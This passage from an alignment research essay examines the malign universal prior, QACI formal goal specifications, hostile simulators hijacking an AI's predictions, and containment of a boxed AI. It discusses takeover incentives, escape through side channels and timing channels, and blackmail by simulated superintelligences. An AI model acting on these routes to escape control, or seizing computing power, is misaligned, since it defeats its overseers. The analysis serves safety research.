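*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a more general form, in which a hypothesis can assign probabilities instead of printing one fixed sequence:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(i)) · σᵢ(x), summed over all hypotheses i.

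Here σᵢ(x) is the probability of the data x under hypothesis i. The hypotheses are numbered in a fixed list, and K(i), the Kolmogorov complexity of i, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number i. A million zeros have a much lower Kolmogorov complexity than a million random digits, because a short loop can print the zeros.

The weights don't depend on running time, so a short program that runs for trillions of years gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes immediately. They do vary with the programming language, since a world that takes 100 bits to describe in one language might take 1,000 in another. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this dependence undermines the claim that the prior is objective. Predictions made with different languages converge as data accumulate, but nobody can compute the prior exactly in any language.

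A formal specification can use the prior anyway, because it needs only a definite value. But whoever writes the specification has to choose a language, and that choice determines which worlds count as simple.

### A universe as the description of one person

Christiano saw problems with this kind of definition before he published his own. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) points out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist mostly of that description. A brain is very intricate, but the universe that produced it may have started simply. Researchers who wanted a model of one mind would then get a whole universe and a rule for finding the person in it. QACI specifies a person this way on purpose, but the specification then also includes everything else in the universe.

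The problem is harder if an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person, because it can work out in advance what the defining experiment will find. If it also controls the person's surroundings, it can decide the result without the person noticing. It could reproduce every brain scan correctly and interfere only when the modelled person sits down at the hypothetical terminal. Christiano also considered a person who realises that others are trying to specify them and changes their own behaviour to influence the outcome. Adjusting the measure of complexity might solve some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

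Christiano later offers the reassurance that observations of a person will soon rule out slightly wrong models. The simulator makes this less reassuring, because the observations can't rule out a simulation that matches all of them.

### How simple worlds could capture the prior

Christiano later made the broader claim that the universal prior is malign, meaning that agents with their own preferences control a considerable part of its predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) lays out the argument in detail.

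Xu begins with an invented language called python^10, in which programmers have to type every character ten times. The shortest version of almost any program uses one command, with each character repeated ten times, to pass ordinary Python code to a Python interpreter. Any safety features of python^10 would offer little protection, because the shortest programs bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type may be indirect. It could simulate the person's room, the Earth or the whole universe, but it could also simulate a different universe in which somebody is simulating this one.

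The argument then has five steps:

1. Very short programs can describe worlds with rich histories. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few rules. Intelligent life could evolve in some of these worlds.
2. Some of the inhabitants gain control of much of their world and learn its physics. If the physics is simple, they can infer that their world has a significant weight in the prior.
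3. Some of them want to influence other worlds, so they look for people who use the prior to make important decisions.
4. A program that predicts data by simulating a world needs a rule for where in that world to read its output. The inhabitants guess which places a short rule would read, and write an exact copy of the decision-maker's data there.
5. When the decision comes, they write whatever continuation serves their aims.

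Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one which only predicts correctly. The program contains only the simulated world's laws, its starting state and the reading rule, and the world's inhabitants work out the deception for themselves as the simulation runs.

The inhabitants also need to predict well only in the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion users of the prior would have a language that makes a given world look especially simple, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. On these guesses, inhabitants who ignored all the other cases would increase their weight in the remaining ones by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. An important decision could therefore be less safe than a trivial one.

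Xu also describes a desperate measure that Christiano once discussed, in which people use the prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Few decisions could be more important, so Xu expects the resulting utility function to represent the aims of agents in some simulated universe. A formal specification that relies on the prior to identify a person is uncomfortably similar to that measure.

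### Counting the bits

Nobody knows how many bits the competing descriptions would need. Xu estimates that the rules of the Game of Life could be written in about 6 bytes in a language well suited to it. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might need 8 more and a reading rule another 2, making 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu is not confident in this figure and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Someone using the prior for an important decision would probably have at least a million bytes of observations, so a program that fits them could easily be long enough to specify a simple universe.

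What matters is the difference between the hostile description and the honest one. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Part of the description | This world (bits) | Hostile world (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 500 | 500 |
| Where to read the data | 300 | 100 |
| The inhabitants decide to try | 0 | 10 |
| They copy this data and not somebody else's | 0 | 170 |
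| Total | 800 | 780 |

The hostile description is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, so its weight is 2^20, or 1,048,576, times as great. The honest description has about a millionth of the combined weight.

The honest description needs 300 bits to find the data because it must specify one computer on one planet and how its memory stores information. Finding the copy in the hostile world takes only 100 bits because the inhabitants put it somewhere easy to find. But the 10 bits in the table mean that only about one such civilisation in a thousand tries this. Those that try must also choose whom to copy, and the 170 bits mean that only one in 2^170 of their copies is of this data.

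If the last entry were 210 instead of 170, the honest description would be 20 bits shorter than the hostile one and would have a million times its weight. Nobody can measure this number, and a small change in it reverses the result, so the argument shows only that hostile agents could dominate the prior.

### Could the inhabitants find the right place to write?

The easiest places to describe may be out of the inhabitants' reach. In the Game of Life, the most natural rule might read one cell from the first moment, long before anything intelligent exists. Another rule might read a cell at every tick, which could be too fast for any machine in that world to control.

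But a camera on Earth is also hard to describe, because it appears late in the universe's history and in an unremarkable place. Xu notes that the hostile world's reading rule only has to be simple compared with others that predict the data equally well, and "start reading at some enormous number" can be a short instruction.

Christiano defended this point at length in comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). The inhabitants could build beacons, such as star-sized patterns of matter or particle collisions at record energies, or just a quadrillion cameras. He thinks far more reading rules would pick up one of these than one particular camera on Earth, which nobody built with such rules in mind.

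Cohen replied that the inhabitants have no way to learn which rule applies. Suppose the computer running their world has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 1.5 × 10^38. The inhabitants can observe everything the computer simulates but nothing about its output. Cohen argued that their guess can be no better than the true odds, however clever they are.

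Christiano accepted that limit but not the conclusion. The inhabitants live in many programs at once, identical except for their reading rules. They don't need to know which one is theirs, as long as more of these programs read their beacon than read the camera. This seems the right comparison, because only relative weight counts in the prior. But Christiano's confidence about beacons rests on intuition about what short programs would read, and nobody has measured that.

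### Why would they bother, and would they cancel out?

The inhabitants would need to simulate vast numbers of worlds to find out who uses the prior and for what, and they could use the same computing power for things they value in their own world. The work would be easier in larger worlds, and they could do it once and then influence many targets. But Xu concedes that if the decisions depended on fine historical detail, the simulations might have to be extremely precise, which would take more computing power.

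Christiano suggests that a civilisation could save resources by deciding at random whether to make the attempt, with a 1% chance of going ahead. This would reduce its weight by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. In the table, the hostile world would still have about 10,000 times the weight of the honest one, or about 99.99% of the total. Cohen objects that sensible agents don't choose their goals by tossing coins. That may be true, but a civilisation with a big enough lead could give up most of its weight and lose almost no influence.

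Different civilisations would also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. One reply is that weight falls so quickly with complexity that a single simple world might dominate any given decision. Another is that rivals could cooperate. Xu imagines 100 equally strong civilisations that each act with 1% probability, so usually only one or two compete for any target. Civilisations in separate worlds might also bargain by predicting what the others would agree to (acausal trade).

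Cancellation would help QACI if it were nearly perfect. Suppose hostile worlds have 99.9999% of the weight and the real user's world has the rest. If the hostile scoring functions gave commands A and B exactly the same score on average, the real user's preference would decide between them. But the user can shift the total by at most one part in a million, so if the hostile scores favoured one command even slightly on average, they would outweigh the user's preference.

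### An oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

Much of this argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. David Matolcsi gives a simpler version in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with aliens and asks the oracle whether going to war or giving up territory will leave its president happier in ten years. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice.

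The oracle reasons that important moments like this are rare in reality but that someone could easily simulate them millions of times, so it is probably in a simulation. The simulators may want to influence real oracles that reason this way. If so, they will make the president look pleased after the decision they favour. The oracle then works out what simulators are likely to want, concludes that their values resemble the aliens' more than humanity's, and predicts that giving up territory will please the president.

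Hubinger and colleagues call a similar problem in predictive models "anthropic capture", and say it limits how unlikely a situation someone can safely ask a predictor to assume. For example, a predictor might assign a probability of one in 10,000 to being in a simulation whose operators could produce any observation. If someone then asks it to assume a one-in-a-million event, the simulation may become the more likely explanation for that event.

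Matolcsi blames the oracle's mistake mainly on using probabilities without considering the stakes. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a small simulation, where surrender is better by 1 point. In the real world, where whole planets depend on the choice, war is better by a million points. The expected gain is 0.999 points from surrender and 1,000 points from war, so people who care about the consequences should choose war even if they agree with the oracle that they are probably simulated.

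QACI doesn't make this correction. Every scoring function gives numbers between 0 and 1, so an answer from a tiny simulation can count for as much as one from a world with billions of people. Leake and Persson wondered whether utility functions over worlds would let the AI account for how little it can affect in a hijacked simulation, but they weren't sure how to do this or whether it would help much.

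Matolcsi doubts that the argument matters in practice, at least in the medium term, because there are more ordinary reasons not to trust an oracle. He also thinks all the possible simulators share an interest in getting people to hand power to an AI that will work out the simulators' values and serve them. If he is right, the simulators' efforts wouldn't fully cancel out.

### A sceptic changes his mind

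Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign prior argument. He thought that if the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, then perhaps its user should too, in which case there is no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains why he now takes the argument more seriously.

The universal prior doesn't take into account that anyone is using it. Under the prior, the data could come from the middle of a star or a cloud of dust, so the fact that they come from a decision-maker's sensors counts as surprising and needs an explanation. Wyeth calls the decision-maker's world Predictoria and the hostile world Adversaria. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so the hypothesis that they produced the data explains this fact with almost no added complexity. But the fact shouldn't count as surprising, because anything that makes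 predictions about a universe from inside it must be a predictor in that universe.

In the invented table, this consideration reduces the 170 bits needed to select the hostile world's target, but not the bits the honest description needs to locate a computer among the stars and dust.

Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, gives another reason to expect a close contest. He supposes that both worlds have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions, and that Adversaria runs a trillion copies of Predictoria. Each copy has about as much weight as the original, so together they have about a trillion times its weight, an advantage of 40 bits. This assumes that a program can point to any one copy as easily as to the original. If it needs 40 extra bits to specify the copy, the advantage disappears.

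Wyeth still guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice. For an attack to work, Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and care very much about worlds it can never visit. It may also have to coordinate with rivals that it can't fully simulate. And whoever uses the prior has to be able to work out roughly what Adversaria wants in order to act on it.

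In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees about the underlying mistake but thinks it affects many more systems. She considers an AI at risk if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason about what kinds of civilisation exist. She expects any sufficiently powerful AI to have the first and third properties, so the best defence would be to remove the second. QACI starts from a description of whole worlds rather than the AI's observations, which may help. But it still has to find a file in each world, which favours worlds where the file is easy to find.

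### Using a prior that nobody can compute

The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises a different difficulty. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. It is hard to see how they could search for worlds where people use it, at least in the strict sense of "use".

According to a reply under the post, understanding a calculation well enough to influence it can take much less computing power than carrying it out, because there are usually many ways to solve a problem, some far more efficient than others. The robot with the shed could act sensibly on a digit of pi that nobody can compute. The inhabitants could likewise reason about what a user of the prior would conclude without reproducing the whole calculation.

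The outer AI can't compute QACI's formula either, so a hostile world can steer the AI only as far as the AI can guess what the agents in that world want. The same limit applies to the winner of a program search.

### Is it a mistake in belief or a problem of decision?

Some critics, including a commenter on Wyeth's post, think a better decision theory could solve the problem. Simulators create copies of a decision-maker because they expect it to give in. If it would never act on the possibility of being simulated, the simulators would have no reason to create the copies, and the hypothesis would lose its support. The commenter suspects that the prior looks malign only to agents with a bad decision theory.

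The reply is that an agent needs beliefs before it can decide anything. To the agent, a hostile hypothesis is part of what it believes about the world. The agent can't ignore its beliefs on the suspicion that they are hostile, because that suspicion is also a belief and comes from the same prior.

Both sides could be right about different agents. Refusing to give in would discourage simulators who can predict the refusal, provided the agent can tell a threat from ordinary evidence. But QACI's formula weights the hostile scoring functions and adds them to the AI's goal, so an AI following QACI couldn't refuse without failing to pursue its goal as written. The people who write the formula would have to build the refusal into it.

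### What the convergence theorem guarantees

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* restates the result that predictions based on the prior become accurate after enough observations if the data come from a source that a computer could simulate. This long-run accuracy doesn't settle whether the prior is malign.

A commenter on Wyeth's post proposed a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of any program in the set by at most that program's length in bits. Another commenter objected that a hypothesis with goals could still save its false prediction for the most useful moment.

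The bound allows this. If the honest description is 800 bits long, the prior could give the truth a probability of about one in a thousand, an error of 10 bits, on 80 separate occasions. These errors would hardly matter to someone forecasting the weather for a century. But QACI's outer AI acts only once, so one bad prediction could be enough for it to do all its damage.

In a related argument, Wyeth says the danger should fade. Very important moments are rare, and the hostile hypotheses lose weight each time one passes without interference. He accepts that this could take many years. Wei Dai adds that the simulators could stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from an up-to-date copy of the real world, in which nothing strange has happened yet.

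### Changing the prior

A *speed prior* gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. This should count against civilisations that have to evolve, learn physics and simulate other worlds before they can write anything. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* couldn't see why a speed prior would fail, since any program that reads its output from an alien simulation of Earth apparently has to simulate the aliens too. But Xu explains that a program that is fast overall may include a search that finds something slower. A world with very fast inhabitants might also still dominate.

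Xu's other suggestion is to choose the prior's programming language at random, using precise historical data. Civilisations that couldn't predict the language wouldn't know whether their world would count as simple, so they would lose most of the benefit of choosing their targets. This works only if simulating the history that determines the language would take them a lot of compute, and if they can't coordinate across worlds to cover every possibility.

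### Mislocations in QACI

Leake distinguishes naive from adversarial mislocations. A naive mislocation happens when the formula finds the file somewhere by accident, such as in a random arrangement of particles. Leake hopes that these accidents will not consistently favour any outcome and will average out to noise. An adversarial mislocation happens when an agent puts the file somewhere so that the formula will find it. Leake mainly expects this from AIs in alien worlds and on Earth, including an AI that QACI itself produces.

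Leake worries that an alien AI could forge the random file, even though one gigabyte contains 8 billion random bits. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. If the AI filled a file by quantum coin tosses, one branch would therefore contain the right bits. That branch would be a tiny fraction of the alien universe, but if the real file also came from quantum randomness, the branch containing it is an equally tiny fraction of our universe, so the improbability would largely cancel out. Leake would like someone who knows more physics to examine this argument.

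The observations, such as a copy of Wikipedia, are little help against a simulator that copies the whole Earth, because the simulated Earth includes Wikipedia.

QACI's other defences have similar gaps:

- **Choosing the earliest match.** This can exclude a late forgery on Earth, but it doesn't compare one world with another.
- **Preferring simple and fast methods.** The real file is stored as tiny physical changes in a piece of hardware, while a forger can put a copy wherever a short, fast program will find it most easily, so this preference may favour the forger.
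- **Making signatures expensive.** Leake and Persson suggest a hash that needs a quantum computer, with the outer AI restricted to an ordinary one. That restriction wouldn't apply to civilisations in other worlds.
- **Bargaining.** The Rose rule doesn't stop a hostile world from having most of the weight in the first place.

The formula may offer more protection by giving more weight to early moments, because roughly the same inverse-square weighting applies to the number of computational steps since a world began. If the forged file appeared after 1,000 times as many steps as the real one, its weight would fall by a factor of a million, which would cancel the 20-bit lead in the invented table. Civilisations that have to evolve and then simulate Earth's whole history might well be that late. But a simulator that reproduced only one office and a few files might need fewer steps than the real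 universe took to produce them.

Once the formula accepts a hostile world, its inhabitants only have to answer the question with their own signed scoring function, which then counts in full within that world.

The decision theory that Leake hopes the users will devise may not help much here, because a hostile world's answer doesn't have to pass through any user. If such worlds have nearly all the weight, the real user's solution is a very small term in the sum, and it can help only if the hostile civilisations predicted it and decided not to try. Leake also suggests linking the file's location to the AI's own action, though Leake and Persson aren't sure a closer link would help much with the failures that worry them.

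## Whether evaluating the specification means running it

Suppose the formula picked out the right user, no hostile world interfered, and the user returned exactly the right goal. The outer AI would still have to learn something about that goal, and it would do so on physical chips, which use electricity and sit in a building with other machines. A leak could start there even if the specification had no flaws.

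The AI only has to reason about the program in the definition, not run it. This is the usual defence, but people use "reasoning about a program" for very different activities, some of which come close to running the program.

### Where reasoning turns into running

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 10^100 one at a time would never finish on a real computer. But the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, so anyone who knows this formula can write down the result in a few minutes without anything physical going through the program's steps.

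In an online discussion of simulation, a commenter imagined the opposite case, in which Bob insists that his computer has no JavaScript interpreter (software that runs JavaScript programs). He says he just has a program that reads JavaScript code, works out what the output would be if somebody ran it, and displays that output, but such a program is obviously an interpreter. Likewise, if an AI's reasoning follows another program's state step by step, the AI is running that program, whatever the AI's designers call it.

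Most useful reasoning falls between these cases. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives an example (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded). In the Game of Life, a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. ARC considers a large grid where 10% of the cells start alive, and looks for an argument that explains why gliders often pass one sensor and then another. One could find out how often this happens by running the grid for 1,000 steps. The crudest alternative is to treat every cell as independent and calculate the chance that it is alive at each step. A cell will be alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, or if it is alive itself and exactly two of them are. If p is the share of live cells now, the share at the next step is

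p′ = 56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶.

This falls from 10% to about 4.8%, then 0.7%, then 0.003%. The calculation is equally short for a grid of any size, and it contains no gliders. But it is badly wrong after the first step or two, because real grids produce gliders and other patterns that survive. ARC expects a better argument to reflect in some way that gliders travel between the sensors.

Agents are much more organised than gliders. A crude estimate is safe because it leaves agents out, but for the same reason it is inaccurate whenever an agent decides the result. In the earlier example of a search for an ethical judge, the outer AI could predict that the winner would score well without representing the winner. To predict which command a winning agent would favour, it would have to represent at least what the agent wanted.

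| How the AI learns about an inner program | What its hardware then contains |
|---|---|
| A general argument, like the formula for the sum | A conclusion about the program |
| A rough model, such as "most agents want more copies of themselves" | An outline of the program's aims |
| A detailed model | Something that makes plans much as the program would |
| A full run | The program itself |

It may be possible to predict an agent's output accurately without running the agent. ARC describes part of its research as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire against the person studying it. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but analysing neurons separately would miss deception, because deception depends on how they interact. The pieces therefore have to be independent of one another as well as simple. This is still a research aim, but if researchers could do it for a capable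 agent, an AI could predict the agent's output from parts that were all harmless.

Reasoning about a program can also lead to mistakes that running it would expose. Another commenter argued that a careful programmer can know what a program does without running it, and offered ten dollars for any input that would break a few-line program for adding up a list. They had overlooked circular lists, where the end leads back to the beginning, so the program never stops adding. The guarantee does hold in a version of the language without circular lists.

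### What the AI could learn from the definition

Christiano argued for estimation because an AI can reason about the hypothetical person's views at least as well as people already do. It would need to understand roughly what the definition describes. He noted that this assumes the process works for the reasons its designers believe. If the hypothetical researchers would reach a good answer only by an accident nobody foresaw, an AI that reasoned like the designers would miss it.

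The commenter who replaced the person's brain data with a cryptographic hash was attacking this argument. An AI that had only the formula couldn't tell that the goal condemns torture, because even if the missing data were only 1,000 bits long, trying every possibility would take about 10^301 attempts. So the AI may not be able to carry out all the reasoning that people can, since people may rely on knowledge the formula doesn't contain, such as whose data went into the hash.

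The hash is an extreme case, but the commenter doubted that ordinary brain data would be much better. To learn a person's views from a scan, the AI would have to build a working model of a human. At the start, it might have only about as much computing power as a brain emulation needs, give or take a factor of a hundred.

Christiano's reply, that the AI could borrow people's models of one another, is stronger if the AI can observe the world. A hash is hard to reverse but easy to check. If the original scan is still on a laboratory's disk, an AI that finds it can hash it, confirm the match, and then study the person. The objection therefore applies mainly to an AI that has only the formula. Christiano wasn't sure about this step, because an AI that treats its surroundings as a draw from the universal prior might not make the right inferences from them about mathematics.

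Leake also says that the AI could ask people. Leake doesn't expect it to need much help, but regards the option as proof that reasonable estimates are possible. However, the first AI in QACI is supposed to affect the world only through one command. Until it issues that command, it can't ask anyone and has to rely on the data its operators supplied, such as a copy of Wikipedia. Its successor could ask, but only after the first AI has made the most important decision.

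Christiano later accepted part of the criticism. Comparing his 2012 definition with a newer one, he wrote that an AI capable of acquiring power might not be able to reason about anything as abstract as the older one. The newer definition relies on predictions that such an AI should be able to make easily. It refers to people living in the real world under the AI's protection, who each say what they want their own future to look like. This also reduces the risk that they will notice they are hypothetical and behave strangely.

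A commenter objected that a chain of such people could lead into futures the AI considers very unlikely, and that an AI can seek power successfully without being able to predict such futures. Christiano answered that he had in mind people very similar to those who will actually exist, and that even then the AI would reason about them too abstractly to predict any of their statements in detail. He also saw a new problem, which is that people might approve of their own possible future because a bad report would lead the AI to choose another one, and then they would never exist.

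### Taking over computers to find the answer

If the AI can't estimate its goal well with the resources it has, it may try to get more. A participant in the 2012 discussion accepted that, in principle, the AI needn't run the program, but thought it might run it in practice and "eat the universe" to get the computing power.

No amount of computing power would be enough to fully run Christiano's definition, which includes a brute-force search for a model of the brain. But an AI can improve its estimate of the result without finishing the calculation. Because it can never finish, more computing power may always remain useful.

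Another participant illustrated the resulting danger with a simpler plan, in which an AI hands control to a team of emulated researchers once they have finished their work. Until then, human values don't guide the AI. Its goal is to run the emulation, and it has no reason to protect the people outside. The participant called this an "eventually-Friendly AI" and thought it might destroy the existing world before it became friendly.

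A third participant thought this unlikely under Christiano's definition. An AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would serve its goal could probably also see that it should avoid destroying anything. This participant worried more that an AI with realistic computing power wouldn't manage to do anything at all. The reply was that if the definition is hopelessly complicated, the AI might never get past the destructive stage and would consume the universe without producing anything of value.

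Whether the AI holds back depends partly on what its goal covers. Suppose it expects a score of 0.80 if it proceeds cautiously. If it takes over the world's computers, it will find a better plan and score 0.95, unless the returned value condemns the takeover, in which case it will score 0.10. Let q be the probability it gives to that condemnation. Under Christiano's specification, where the hypothetical researchers can score the whole history of the world, a takeover is worth

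0.95(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.95 − 0.85q,

which is less than 0.80 once q is above about 0.18. An AI that saw even a one-in-five chance of condemnation would therefore proceed cautiously. It would need only a rough idea of what people care about, but it would need to have that idea before it became able to take over anything.

In QACI, the first AI's score depends only on the command it outputs. If a takeover would help it find a command worth 0.81 instead of 0.80, it has reason to take over, even if it is certain that the user would be horrified. Leake says that this AI would kill everyone to get as much computing power as possible if it could. Leake hopes that an AI would avoid damage because it can guess the user's wishes, but this hope applies to the successor, which the user's scoring function can take into account.

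### Hosting a hostile mind

The outer AI itself would carry out a takeover, but estimation could also give another mind a chance to act if the AI models that mind in enough detail. In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, recommends designing the first advanced AI not to think about alien civilisations at all unless its designers are extremely confident in its values and robustness.

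One of his reasons is that the AI might simulate a hostile superintelligence, which might break out of the simulation. Security researchers take a similar risk when they run a computer virus inside a simulated machine, because a real processor carries out the virus's instructions and a fault in the simulator may let the virus reach the rest of the computer. The AI might also give in to blackmail, for example if it predicted that a paperclip maximiser would do something terrible unless the AI changed its own goal to making paperclips and hid the change from its programmers. Or it might come to believe that it was in a simulation. Even if nothing escaped, the AI might harm conscious beings in the simulated civilisation, which Yudkowsky calls mindcrime.

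In all these cases, the danger comes from what the AI computes on its own hardware. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* notes that the direct harm comes from the local AI's model of the distant mind, not from that mind itself. A distant superintelligence might have trillions of computers and still be unable to coerce an AI that never thought about it.

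An AI that follows QACI can't easily avoid thinking about such minds. If hostile worlds carry much of the formula's weight, the AI can't estimate the result accurately without working out what their inhabitants want. Pursuing its goal more faithfully therefore makes Yudkowsky's advice harder to follow. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, instead considers deliberately making an AI's actions depend on what it believes distant superintelligences would do, but only as a fallback in case better solutions are too difficult.

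Christiano finds the worry about simulated superintelligences "really unconcerning". He thinks it matters only if ordinary AI development is so slow that speculating about aliens becomes the best way to produce a powerful AI. He also argues that an AI with enough computing power for such simulations would probably think about how to think. It would then need an accurate idea of its own robustness, but its designers have to solve that problem anyway. He adds that researchers who raise strange concerns on weak evidence will make it harder for others to raise serious ones.

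Yudkowsky replies that he is worried about an AI whose designers have limited how much it tries to do. Such an AI might have enormous computing power and use only a fraction of it. A hostile program inside it would be smaller, but nothing would limit how hard that program tried.

QACI's outer AI isn't limited in this way, since it tries to get the highest score it can. It should have a reason to protect its hardware, because a program that took over its output could ruin the score. But Leake also says that this AI might drop an anvil on its own head, because it doesn't think of itself as part of the world. If so, it may also fail to see the danger of running a hostile program.

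Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about the AI that believes it is simulated. Christiano (2015) distinguishes an AI that makes a few mistakes because of this belief from one that is 99.999% convinced and could make tens of thousands. In the milder case, people can limit the damage by correcting each mistake, provided a few simultaneous mistakes can't do much harm. He regards the severe case as a failure to learn, because the AI ought to conclude after a hundred wrong predictions that it isn't in a simulation. Yudkowsky answers that a distant superintelligence might really run a million copies of the AI, and a method that removes only false beliefs wouldn't help if the belief was true. Correction would come too late for the first AI in QACI anyway, because it acts only once.

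### An AI that avoids modelling minds

An AI could follow Yudkowsky's advice if it had a general restriction on how it models minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that can model minds only in ways its designers have approved as safe. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists who studied behaviour without discussing what went on in people's heads. Such an AI could be very good at physics and engineering, but it would be less able to manipulate its programmers and wouldn't simulate conscious people or hostile superintelligences.

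To build it, the designers would need a test that recognises whenever the AI starts to model a person, including by modelling something that people have partly influenced. They would also need a test for computations that might be conscious, and both tests would have to keep working as the AI changed itself. Human overseers could approve each new topic instead, but if the AI tried to open a new topic about people every second, they would have to check 86,400 requests a day.

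Christiano doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also thinks that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has a deep flaw that will cause trouble in other ways.

A formal specification faces a more basic difficulty because its goal is whatever a certain person would conclude. An AI that can't model people in detail might still know that nearly everyone opposes torture, which would be enough to rule out many terrible actions. But it would struggle to choose between two reasonable plans on which thoughtful people might disagree. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the restriction would rule out several obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value.

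### Circuits that used the room around them

A *side channel* is a physical effect of running a computation other than its intended output. A working processor gives off heat and radio waves, and its power use varies with what it is doing. Outside conditions can also affect the processor. Two experiments with evolved circuits show that a search can easily come to depend on such effects.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using 100 cells and no clock. Many people thought this was impossible, since each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly.

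His computer began with 50 random circuits, tried each on the real chip for five seconds, and bred the next 50 mostly from the better ones, with random changes. Over 5,000 generations it tested about 250,000 of the 2^1800 (roughly 10^542) possible circuits. This took two to three weeks, and the final circuit worked perfectly.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to find which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of these had no connected path to the output. The logic unit in one cell sent its result nowhere, but the circuit worked very badly when he held that result constant. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

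*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for a circuit, built from ten transistors, that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits produced no steady signal of their own but scored well by picking up and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, because the scoring rule rewarded any strong signal, even noise. Nobody had given these circuits an aerial, but the metal tracks on the circuit board served as one.

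Some other circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while the instrument measuring them was connected, because it formed part of their wiring. Bird and Layzell conclude that such a search may exploit any physical characteristic that can influence a circuit's behaviour.

These searches used no knowledge of radio and selected circuits only for high scores. They found the effects because the experimenters tested each circuit in the real world. Bird and Layzell argue that finding such effects is practically impossible in a simulation, where the experimenter decides beforehand which effects exist. An inner optimiser that exists only in a definition likewise has no side channels in the real world. If the outer AI runs the optimiser, though, the optimiser uses a real chip in a real room,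 as Thompson's circuits did.

These experiments don't show that an ordinary program would escape a computer by chance. Computers treat every signal as a 0 or a 1, which hides most of the small effects that the evolved circuits used. A search that has access only to these digital results gets little reward for picking up a radio wave. The circuits also received signals from their surroundings, and neither experiment shows a circuit sending a signal to control another machine.

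A much stronger search could make up for some of this. An agent that understood physics and knew enough about its hardware could plan to use a side channel instead of stumbling on one over 250,000 trials. The outer AI might learn about the hardware from its own source code and a copy of Wikipedia. An inner optimiser might learn about it too, if the AI was modelling it together with a detailed version of Earth.

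The evolved circuits were fragile. Swapping the transistors in one of Layzell's circuits for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%, and Thompson's best circuit lost about 7% of its score when he moved it to another part of the same chip. An attack through a side channel might be just as specific to one machine, but it would only have to work on the machine running the outer AI.

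Thompson and Layzell could measure their circuits for as long as they liked, and they still couldn't fully explain how the circuits worked. People guarding an AI would have to identify the effects it might use before it used them.

Leake deliberately doesn't use the AI's goal to prevent harm through side channels "such as hardware attacks", so nobody trains or instructs the AI to avoid such harm. Leake thinks a goal without this requirement will be much easier to get right than one that makes the AI care about all its effects on the world. But the operators then have to contain an AI that would score better if it got out, because it could use more computers to choose its command.

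## What a seal around the evaluation would have to do

Leake wants the operators to box the outer AI so that its one command is the only way it can affect the world. To judge whether a box does this, they have to determine which physical effects it blocks, which output it allows, and how many bits that output can carry.

*Containment* holds if the computation affects the outside world only through its permitted output. Two computations that produce the same output must therefore have the same effect outside. An n-bit output has 2^n possible values, so the computation can lead to at most 2^n different outcomes in the outside world.

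The seal would have to block heat, radio waves and changes in power use, since the evolved circuits came to depend on signals nobody had meant them to receive. It would also have to block ordinary network connections, which people can overlook, as Anthropic did before its models broke into outside systems.

The seal would also have to fix when the answer is released, because timing can carry information. In Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a filter accepts messages from a hostile AI for ten minutes and passes on a yes or a no exactly when the time is up. If the AI could choose which of those 600 seconds the answer arrived in, it would have 1,200 possible messages, which is just over 10 bits instead of one.

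Perfect containment does not make the output good. Armstrong and O'Rourke write that even with perfect boxing "the AI can affect the world through its answers". Suppose the outer AI is behind a perfect seal when it works out that the agent won the earlier search for an ethical judge. It prints command B, which copies the agent onto every computer it can reach. The seal lets the command through to the operators, as it is meant to, and they run it.

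### A simulated world with no way out

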